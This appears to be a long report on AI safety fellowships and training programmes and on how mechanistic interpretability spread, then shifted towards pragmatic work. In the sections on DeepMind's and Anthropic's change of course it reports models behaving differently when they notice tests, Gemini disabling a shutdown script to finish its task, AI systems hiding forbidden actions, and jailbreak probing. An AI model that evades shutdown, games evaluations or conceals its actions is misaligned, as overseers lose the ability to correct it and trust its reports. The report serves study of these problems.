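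Anthropic announced its own programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program, in December 2024. It planned for 10 to 15 fellows to spend six months on projects with Anthropic mentors, and it paid their stipends and computing costs. The topics were scalable oversight, robustness and control, model organisms, and interpretability, all of which Anthropic's safety teams were already studying. Fellows could work from shared offices in Berkeley or London. They were not employees, and they mainly used openly available models and public interfaces, which limits how much of the early programme's influence can be attributed to privileged access to models. Anthropic later said that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort had joined the company full-time.

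That figure is too high for hiring to be a side effect of the fellowship. A company that hires so many of its fellows has reason to choose applicants who would fit its teams and to give them projects close to the work they would do there. Applicants know this, so someone who hopes for a job at Anthropic has reason to prefer model organisms to, say, decision theory even before meeting a mentor.

OpenAI's residency is closer to ordinary recruitment. It pays people from other fields, such as physics or neuroscience, a salary for six months and aims to move them into permanent research posts. It covers AI research in general, so whether residents work on alignment depends on the team they join. Such a residency can bring outside skills into a company, but residents work on problems the company has already chosen.

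The Astra Fellowship falls between these models. Constellation, which runs the large shared office in Berkeley, hosts it and matches fellows with mentors from companies, nonprofits and policy groups. The first cohort ran alongside MATS in early 2024, and the two programmes drew on overlapping groups of people. Constellation set the same stipend as MATS, $30 an hour. Asked what they would have done without MATS, one fellow named Astra, and some mentors said they would have mentored elsewhere, possibly at Constellation. When Constellation relaunched Astra in 2025, it said that more than 80 per cent of the first cohort were working full-time on AI safety. MATS reports a similar figure, and neither programme provides a comparison group.

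Staff move between these programmes too. According to Kidd, former members of the MATS team relaunched Astra and manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on safety. Applicants rejected by one programme can try another, but they will often find the same kinds of mentor there, and sometimes the same people.

Some alignment researchers object to training people for companies that build the most advanced AI. A commenter on MATS's 2024 retrospective argued that such companies can attract and pay for talent without help, whereas governments struggle to. MATS accepted that well-meaning young researchers might change their values after joining a company, or find it hard to raise an alarm there, but replied that mentors had rated the median fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10. The mentors gave those ratings before most fellows had taken a company job, so the ratings are weak evidence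 of what happens afterwards. Only one of the 72 respondents to the 2024 survey reported working on making AI more capable, as did two more alumni who replied late. MATS lists two of these three as working on the initial training of models at Anthropic.

### Skills or agendas

Defenders of mentoring can say that research depends on judgement nobody has written down, such as when to abandon an experiment or which surprising result is probably a bug. Newcomers learn this judgement by working with someone who has it. On this view, the mentor's topic is mainly practice, and the fellow leaves able to work on anything. A more sceptical reading is that fellowships give established researchers free assistants, who learn to see the field as their mentors do and later train others the same way.

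It is hard to tell from fellows' own accounts whether they acquired good judgement or their mentors' opinions. One alumnus said the best part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". That could describe either, and the two may feel the same to the fellow. Another fellow praised a mentor for consistently good advice about research directions and thought they would have done far less valuable work alone, but they had presumably learned what counts as valuable at least partly from that mentor.

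Mentors' ratings don't help much either. MATS found that mentors' scores for four separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had based them all on one general impression. A fellow who became a better researcher could therefore get the same marks as one who became a more agreeable collaborator.

There is reasonable evidence that fellows learn something they can use elsewhere. Skill was the most common answer in the 2025 survey, and some alumni have left their mentor's subject. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in winter 2022–23 and became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped to organise two conferences that led to developmental interpretability, an agenda his mentor had not set. MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* describes a mathematician from geometric group theory who brought new tools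 to an established problem in the field by using category theory to extend an existing theory of how agents form concepts.

But mentors have limited time to pass on their judgement. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, or about 20 hours over the programme. That is plenty of time to assign a topic and correct a plan, but little for an apprenticeship. Fellows spent far more time with one another, which may be why so many valued their peers. If those peers all work in streams that the same advisers approved, they can teach a fellow more about the field without leading them far outside it.

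Mentors' incentives also favour continuity. One of the benefits they cited most often was "advancing my particular projects". For 95 per cent of them, another fellow would have taken time from their own research, so they had good reason to prefer fellows who would contribute to it. Fellows can also become mentors quickly. At least three of the 16 new mentors in winter 2023–24, Hoogland, Jessica Rumbelow and Asa Cooper Stickland, had been fellows no more than two years earlier.

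On balance, the sceptical reading better describes the usual case, at least for fellows' choice of topic during the programme and their first job after it. Hoogland's case shows that a fellow can leave with a different agenda, and his return as a mentor shows how quickly MATS can then spread it. To judge whether he is a rare exception, we would need to know how many alumni still work on their mentor's problem after two or three years. MATS does not seem to have published this number, though it knows every fellow's stream and keeps a list of their publications.

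## How training programmes spread mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nanda works at Google DeepMind and is one of the field's founding figures. Many newcomers arrived through courses and fellowships. DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work did much to attract people to the field, have since turned away from its original goal of understanding a network completely. Comparing the dates of the fellows' papers and the companies' announcements would show whether the fellows or the companies moved first.

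### Splitting a network's activity into features

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Early researchers found that some neurons, the units that produce these numbers, responded to several unrelated things, which makes the numbers harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept. The most famous of these neurons, in a network that classified images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

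The usual explanation is superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons, rather than as a single neuron. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a concept is present, we project the network's activity onto that concept's direction and treat negative results as zero. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and zero for the others. If A and B are both present, the activity adds up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads only 0.5. The scheme works well when few concepts occur at once, but the first neuron reacts to all three, so looking at it alone doesn't help much in identifying which are present.

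A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the directions. It takes a list of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds the original from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training adjusts the W's and b's to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

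The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W₂ must keep a fixed length, or training could shrink the features and enlarge W₂ to compensate. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When its researchers increased the feature's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

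Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so for a long time researchers compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations from a few features. This measure can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

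### From OpenAI to a residency in Berkeley

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah worked at OpenAI on circuits, small groups of connected neurons that together do something recognisable, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows. Olah then helped found Anthropic, where his team turned to language models.

Redwood Research tried to bring many newcomers into this work at once. In October 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau and colleagues, 2022) invited people to Berkeley for that winter. Redwood paid the participants and did not require experience in interpretability. It wanted to test whether a larger group working in parallel could produce many explanations like the one it had recently published for GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. Redwood's researchers had identified 26 attention heads, the components that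 move information between words, that the model uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

In its month-long REMIX programme, Redwood Research gave participants both a topic and a method, causal scrubbing. A researcher using this method states a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what information they carry. The researcher then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If the behaviour persists, the hypothesis has passed a fairly demanding test. Redwood's staff directed the research by default, and participants did not need to bring their own plans. Redwood had thus chosen the agenda before anyone came to Berkeley, with the help of about $20m from Open Philanthropy.

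Redwood later moved most of its effort away from interpretability. MATS's *Redwood Research* page lists its mentors mostly under AI control and the study of misaligned models, with interpretability a minor subject. But Arthur Conmy, who had worked with Redwood and co-authored the GPT-2 study, joined Nanda's team at DeepMind and continued to work on interpretability.

### Exercises, mentors and problem lists

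ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course of several weeks in London for about 30 people at a time. Participants build a small language model from scratch and then repeat published interpretability experiments, including the one on Mary and John. They also study reinforcement learning and ways to test models. The exercises are free online, and many people have used them without attending the course. According to Transformer, the same small circle of donors funds both ARENA and MATS. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of the curriculum, later joined DeepMind's interpretability team too.

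MATS fellows learn mechanistic interpretability from each other as well as from mentors. According to MATS, some fellows ran their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability and linear algebra in the winter of 2022–23. Working in the same building is likely to encourage this, though people who join a study group are presumably already curious about the subject.

Nanda became the best-known mentor. According to 80,000 Hours, by 2025 he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. He also wrote TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing a model's activations, and in 2022 he published a list of 200 open problems, many of them suitable for beginners. DeepMind released ready-made autoencoders for its open Gemma models, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone enter a sentence and see which features it activates.

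A later list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), came from a much wider group of at least 25 people. Six gave Apollo Research as their affiliation, three Anthropic and two DeepMind, while others worked at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern University, several nonprofits and MATS itself. By then interpretability researchers had also held their own workshop at ICML in Vienna in 2024, and another followed at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025.

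With free software and lists of problems, a student in Nairobi, for example, could find a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the tools to work on it and the names of possible collaborators without going to Berkeley. Shared offices also make these easier to find, but the software and lists had already removed much of the difficulty.

MATS fellows also helped start the enthusiasm for autoencoders. In September 2023 a group including the fellow Hoagy Cunningham showed that autoencoders could find readable features in language models. The next month Anthropic published a longer study, in which it scored neurons and autoencoder features from a small model on how easily a person could interpret them. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and the features scored far higher.

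### Why so many people chose it

Interpretability suits a short fellowship. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, and fellows can examine the internals of any model whose developer has released its weights, though not those of Claude. Small models also have many unexplained behaviours, so a beginner has a fair chance of finding something new in ten weeks. Exercises are easy to write because a student can change part of the network and see the effect immediately. But fellows can test models for dangerous behaviour just as cheaply, often without needing the weights, so low cost alone cannot explain why interpretability did better than other subjects.

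The results of autumn 2023 probably explain some of the difference. They suggested that an obstacle that had held up the field since 2020 might have a general solution. The MATS cohort that leaned so heavily towards interpretability began a few months later, and a newcomer who had read these papers would understandably have wanted to join in.

Former fellows who came back as mentors, and jobs on the interpretability teams at Anthropic and DeepMind, reinforced the attraction. Commercial interest has lasted. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, the interpretability start-up where Cammarata now works, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

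Researchers' tastes also helped interpretability spread. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), members of DeepMind's team admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards "fancy", intellectually satisfying techniques. They expect the field to do more curiosity-driven science than it should because researchers enjoy it. If they are right, programmes that select mathematically able people and let them rank mentors would have ended up with a lot of interpretability research in any city.

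### Two criticisms from outside

Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models long before the fellowships existed, and have held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. In their 2024 paper "Mechanistic?", Naomi Saphra of Harvard and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how a second community grew up beside this one, and they separate four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strict technical sense, mechanistic work makes a causal claim about how a network produces its output. In the looser technical sense, it includes any study of a network's internals. The other two uses are cultural, and refer either to the community that formed around alignment or to everyone who does interpretability. The label may therefore reflect a researcher's community rather than their methods.

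Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an unflattering account of why academics adopted the label, which Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Other language researchers told Transformer that the new trainees rarely engaged with mainstream academic venues and kept reinventing existing methods. This complaint looks stronger in hindsight, because linear probes, which the older community had used for years, later beat autoencoders in several tests.

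Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects mechanistic interpretability as a project. He has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed that surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He mainly argues that a large network may be too complex for any explanation a person could hold in mind, much as nobody can predict the weather by following individual molecules. He would rather study how a whole network represents something like honesty. Hendrycks also appears to have written a comment on the DeepMind team's article, since the commenter links to his articles as their own. The commenter blames the field's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

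Funders supported the programmes that taught interpretability, but they also supported many other subjects through the same programmes. Hendrycks may be right about how the surge in interpretability began, but by 2024 some grantmakers were on the panel that helped MATS reduce interpretability's share of its mentors.

In response to critics who call interpretability futile, Nanda and colleagues concede that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far off, but they think partial understanding has already been useful. Sam Marks of Anthropic argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Marks sees the most value in cases where ordinary training data cannot distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model that tells people what is true and one that tells people what they believe will give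 the same answers whenever the people are right, and only the models' internals may show the difference.

Cammarata thinks neural networks are easier to interpret than pessimists believe, and that the field accepted superposition largely because of a single circuit, published in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now thinks they misread it and knows of no second example of the right kind. Ordinary improvements to the design of the same image network made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In early checks of a much larger language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted neurons' positive and negative responses separately and found that roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, while 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

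Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Anthropic's researchers still take superposition seriously. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give it as a reason why a network's connections are hard to read even after someone has found good features. But if Cammarata is right, hundreds of people spent years on tools for separating features that were never very entangled, partly because the courses and papers they learned from all repeated the same example.

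### The fellows' test of autoencoders

In late 2024 two fellows in Nanda's MATS stream, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, set out to show that autoencoders had a practical use. They chose probing, or training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the activations. They expected a probe built from a few meaningful autoencoder features to learn better from scarce or messy data.

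In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and three co-authors, including Nanda, tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a practitioner's usual methods improved results. They collected 113 tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they did what a sensible practitioner would do, picking the best of five ordinary methods on one set of data and measuring it on another. They then repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes among the available methods and found no consistent advantage.

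The fellows' own summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, shows how easily they could have concluded the opposite. When they combined features from all the words in a text, the share of tasks on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last word. When a competing probe could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. The fellows write that this kept happening, and that they had really wanted autoencoders to win.

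One reader objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a probe in this comparison, because autoencoders are meant to discover concepts nobody thought to look for, and a probe can't be trained until someone names the concept. That is a reasonable limit on the result, but the result still counts against the broader hope that autoencoders would be better for most practical purposes.

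### DeepMind changes course

DeepMind's interpretability team had spent most of 2024 on autoencoders. At about the same time as the fellows, it ran its own test of probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained the probes on some jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's safety training, and tested them on new ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that autoencoder probes did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. The autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its own data, but it still gave basic research on them lower priority, citing the fellows' paper and several other negative results.

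Marks objected that the experiment tested a different idea, namely that classifiers work better on new data when they rely on a few understandable concepts. An autoencoder could describe a network perfectly and still fail such a test. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision did not depend on this one experiment, since several attempts at practical tasks had failed and the few successes seemed contrived.

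In December 2025 the team announced a wider change. The team would start from a problem that mattered for safety, find a task on current models that measured progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Exploratory work could continue, but the team would check after about two weeks whether it was making progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was mainly improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations.

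His favourite example came from Anthropic. In the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference as the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

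In another of DeepMind's examples, researchers did not need to look inside the model. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time.

Some critics of the new approach want more basic science. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and want some of the field to continue doing basic science, but they think the next person to join should probably do something more practical.

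### Anthropic and its fellows

Anthropic moved in the same direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on a complete account of how models work, but now mostly chooses projects that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One main reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Another was that AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

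The team has had more success translating activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that such tools now support Anthropic's production monitors, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

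Kantamneni, who had tested autoencoders at MATS, is a lead author on that paper. Engels went to DeepMind and is a co-author of its 2025 article on pragmatic interpretability. For these two, at least, the fellowship led to work on the next agenda rather than the old one.

### Whether fellows led or followed

The fellows published first in both cases. Cunningham's group published on autoencoders a few weeks before Anthropic, and Kantamneni and Engels published their negative result a month before DeepMind announced its decision. These short gaps mostly show that both sides were working on the same thing at the same time. Two of Kantamneni and Engels's three co-authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were also on the DeepMind team that made the decision, so the fellows were partly testing their mentor's doubts. Their contribution was still substantial, because a team that has spent a year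 on a technique may find it useful to have newcomers compare it carefully with simple alternatives.

MATS cut back on interpretability before either company did, but it did so for balance, not because it had concluded that autoencoders were failing.

Recent projects in Anthropic's own fellowship follow the company's work more closely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a fellow's improvement to the Jacobian lens, a tool Anthropic had recently introduced for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is more of a departure, using the model's own neurons instead of autoencoders, as Cammarata recommends. These neurons steered models about as well as trained tools did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Jasmine Shone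 did this work as an Anthropic fellow and published it ten days before Lindsey's update, too late to have caused a change that had been under way for a year.

Published papers may overstate the companies' influence, because fellows can only publish on projects that a mentor agreed to supervise. Applications would show what newcomers wanted to study before anyone assigned them a topic. MATS could calculate the share of applicants who chose interpretability mentors in each round. If that share was already falling before February 2025, newcomers had started to lose interest before their mentors published any discouraging results.

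## Programmes built to produce different agendas: AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and Refine

Courses and mentors helped interpretability spread by giving newcomers a ready-made subject. Three programmes tried instead to bring in subjects the field was neglecting. AI Safety Camp lets volunteers propose projects, PIBBSS recruits researchers from other disciplines, and Refine, which ran once in 2022, asked newcomers to invent their own research agendas.

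### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began in 2018. Its organisers want to reach people outside the Bay Area and London, and argue that a field still confused about its basic questions needs a wide range of approaches. The early camps met in person, and later ones moved online. One former participant recalls that about 80 per cent of applicants got into the first camp, when few people had heard of AI safety and those who applied were usually serious about it.

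Anyone with an idea and some research experience can apply to lead a project at AI Safety Camp. According to the camp, the organisers help accepted leads turn their ideas into plans, and each lead then picks a team from the people who apply to join. The 2026 teams worked together for three months. The camp requires less experience of its leads than MATS requires of its mentors. This allows it to run many projects at once, but some leads are learning to do research along with their teams.

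The 2024 camp had 130 participants and 26 projects, on subjects from agent foundations to copyright litigation. In 2025 the camp had a category for stopping or pausing AI, including a project to expand the campaign group PauseAI. One 2026 project planned a YouTube channel of short videos. In another, Groundless Alignment invited people to design infrastructure for a period when AI is cheap and fast but only moderately intelligent. Much of the added variety has therefore been in advocacy rather than technical research. That partly reflects the organisers, since Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the projects on pausing AI, also works on the limits of controlling AI.

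The camp commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* from Arb Research, a consultancy whose two directors had attended the camp. Their colleague Sam Holton looked up what 101 participants in the fourth to sixth camps had published. Twenty-one had their first AI publication after the camp, not counting the camp project. Holton then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Arb concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

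These figures are uncertain because Holton had no comparison group, and some of the eight might have started publishing anyway. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment. If it made no difference to the 225 people who did not reply, the rate falls to 1.6 per cent. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000 on Arb's assumptions, so at that rate each new researcher would cost about $37,000 to $187,000.

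Arb also counted researchers rather than agendas. The alumni it highlights mostly joined organisations that already had research programmes, such as Fabien Roger at Redwood Research and Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo Research. The projects that won further funding are better evidence of variety in agendas. AI Safety Camp lists the grants used for this table, which also shows how the projects' subjects changed between editions.

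| Edition | Project | Later grants | Share from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded rationality | $30,000 | None |
| 3 | Modelling cooperation | $240,000 | $216,000 |
| 4 | Survey | $5,000 | None |
| 5 | Pessimistic agents | $3,000 | None |
| 5 | Alignment with several objectives | $46,000 | None |
| 6 | Language models as tools for alignment | $10,000 | None |
| 6 | Modularity | $125,000 | None |
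| 7 | "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" | $305,000 | $305,000 |
| 8 | Policy proposals for high-risk AI | $594,000 | $184,000 |
| 9 | Data disclosure | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 9 | VAISU, the online unconference | $10,000 | None |

The listed funding totals about $1.4m, almost two-thirds of which went to two projects. Open Philanthropy is listed only once, for the $200,000 it gave the policy project. The project on inherent non-safety, whose title suggests it questioned whether anyone can make very capable AI safe at all, got all its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Without that money, it might have ended with the camp. The list leaves out projects that applied for money and got none, so readers cannot tell from it whether unusual projects failed more often than conventional ones.

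The camp has struggled to raise money, and in early 2024 the organisers warned that they might have to stop. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* saw a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had a good reason for declining, and asked whether anyone had written down the case against the camp. Another reader passed on the complaint that its scope was "way too broad", and suggested letting donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. The organisers had generally avoided this because it could cause conflict among participants, and they were reluctant to take on the extra administration. The camp is harder to fund because few donors like everything it does, although that variety is supposed to be its justification.

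The eleventh edition went ahead from January to April 2026. Meanwhile, AI Safety Camp was trying to raise $126,000 to cover the basic costs of a twelfth, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching donations until the end of March. The organisers plan to look more closely at the assumptions behind proposals and favour neglected work, particularly on slowing AI development.

### PIBBSS

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its founders thought that people who study brains, evolution, markets or laws know things about intelligent behaviour that alignment researchers could use, but that differences between the disciplines kept the two groups apart. In 2022 they started a summer fellowship for people with graduate-level research experience.

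Of the first 20 fellows, about five were philosophers. Four came from neuroscience or cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. There were also two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers had hoped to attract more people from legal and political theory.

The fellows first spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. For the next 12 weeks they worked on a project with an experienced alignment researcher and received a stipend of $3,000 a month. They met at retreats near Oxford and Prague and could use a shared office in Prague, but did not have to live there.

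Although the fellows came from unusual disciplines, many of their projects joined existing lines of alignment research. About five fellows worked on agent foundations, and another five on basic questions about machine learning systems, such as how to interpret them or whether they might deceive people. Four studied complex systems, and two each worked on digital minds, the ethics of machine learning, and experiments.

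PIBBSS reported that about half of the projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum. Philosophers and physicists could use much of their own vocabulary in these projects, and needed only a little guidance towards the questions that mattered for alignment. Projects that applied a field such as evolutionary biology to trained neural networks were harder, because nobody had worked out in enough detail how the two correspond. Most of the fellows who succeeded at them already knew some machine learning.

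The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress and that the programme had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. This is their own assessment, made within a year, but selection is less likely to explain these results than at MATS, where many fellows would have done alignment research anyway. The organisers' main disappointment was how little the fellows published during the summer. Many wanted academic careers and aimed for journal papers, although forum posts would have brought criticism sooner.

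The work of Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, is a good example of an outside discipline leading to lasting research. In 2024, while he was a PIBBSS affiliate, a role for people who can already work independently, he published a result with the physicist Paul Riechers and others. They used computational mechanics, a branch of physics, to predict what the type of network used in language models should represent internally. Suppose a machine with three hidden states produces a string of symbols. An observer who knows how the machine works, but cannot see its state, gives each state a probability and updates all three after every symbol. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can plot them as a point in a triangle, and for some machines the possible points form a fractal. Shai's group trained a small network only to predict the next symbol, then found the same fractal in its activations.

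Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation that continues this work. PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit, because Shai had started on a grant from another source and Riechers was at MATS for some of the time. But the method came from physics, and no alignment mentor had to supply it.

PIBBSS now calls itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) but has kept the old name for its fellowship. It hosted the summer 2026 cohort in London and planned another for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The fellowship has more than 73 alumni and still invites linguists, political theorists and media scholars to apply. The organisation's work also has a strong mathematical side. For instance, PrincInt has advertised a postdoctoral post for researchers to apply methods from physics to interpreting neural networks.

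### Refine

Adam Shimi, who led a research team at the London start-up Conjecture, argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that mentoring reduces variety, because newcomers who learn alignment from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is. Those who start alone get almost no feedback, and many wrongly believe that they must first master machine learning or read everything on the subject. Shimi did not expect any existing approach to solve alignment by itself, so he wanted more people to try very different ones.

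He looked first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. But only one of the five was relatively new to the subject, and Linsefors had been running alignment unconferences since 2019.

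The programme ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London office, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people reason about alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas. Each would propose an idea, discuss its assumptions and weak points with Shimi, and either take it further or write it up and start again. Shimi was a general critic and did not assign topics.

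This arrangement had no mentors, but established researchers still influenced the participants. Before the programme began, participants read essays by Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Evan Hubinger and two other established researchers. Five researchers, including Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, agreed to judge the results. Participants who wanted the judges' approval had some reason to propose ideas the judges would recognise.

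The five participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum. Bricman, for example, wrote about tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, and Chin about treating AI safety as an engineering problem. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi nevertheless scored the programme zero out of five on its original goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these did not differ radically from existing approaches. One was still working out an idea, another had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the last wanted to learn more before starting research.

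Shimi first blamed recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so his applicants were alike in many ways, and he said there was "no way" he would have found a linguist or a sociologist. He also said that all five people he admitted needed to improve in at least one quality that independent research demands, such as generating ideas or tolerating the emotional and financial strain. Finally, he thought he had spent too much time on his own theories and too little on exercises, on finding holes in existing work and on a quick tour of the field.

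Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to others. He thought he had a promising way to work on that question himself. Refine never ran again. He expected MATS and PIBBSS to cover most of what it had offered, except perhaps for reaching people with very different backgrounds. AFFINE has since pursued part of Refine's aim through a retreat where participants tutor one another and look for new ways to frame the alignment problem.

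Zero out of five may be too harsh a judgement of Refine. All the participants said the programme was more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and few people produce a radically new agenda in three months. Gietelink Oldenziel later helped to organise the Iliad conferences and worked with Shai and Riechers on their 2024 result. He may have added more variety to the field by bringing people together than he would have by inventing an agenda, though he could have done this work without Refine.

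### Admission, distance and lasting money

Refine's result suggests that distance from Berkeley is not enough to produce variety. Its participants came from other countries and worked in France and London, but they read the same forum as people in Berkeley. AI Safety Camp also works at a distance, yet its projects are much more varied. Unlike Refine, it lets project leads bring their own subjects without having to impress a panel of established researchers, which seems to explain the variety better than geography does.

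A programme's choice of participants appears to matter more. PIBBSS recruited people with different training from most alignment researchers, and they brought methods that the field had rarely used. It had less success in changing the problems studied, because many fellows applied their methods to subjects that alignment researchers had already chosen.

Being admitted to a programme does not fund a project after the stipend ends. The camp's larger grants went to a few projects, while several sources funded Shai's work until he and Riechers had their own organisation. Participants who need a salary usually have to find an employer with its own agenda. The known jobs of camp alumni include four at Apollo, three at Conjecture and two at Redwood, while two alumni went to PauseAI and one was a founder of the protest group Stop AI. PIBBSS alumni have gone to Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security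 Institute and universities. One camp participant spent four months on a project, attended MATS, and then did independent research funded by grants. People who take such routes may keep their original interests, but nobody seems to have checked how many do.

On this evidence, admission mostly determines whether an unusual project starts, and later funding determines whether it lasts, but the three programmes differed in too many other ways to be sure. A funder could test the claim about funding by holding a lottery among the promising projects at the end of a camp, with another year of funding for the winners. If most of the funded projects continued and most of the others disappeared, lack of money would be the main obstacle. If both groups gave up at the same rate, the problem may have been the ideas.

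### Whether newcomers should start their own agendas

Many people who train researchers think newcomers should begin with an established agenda. In the discussion of Arb's assessment, a defender of MATS's mentor-led model argued that becoming a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that newcomers often need an apprenticeship. Others add that new directions often emerge while someone works through an old one. A beginner who starts from nothing may spend a year rediscovering a known dead end, and most new agendas will be weak even if able people propose them.

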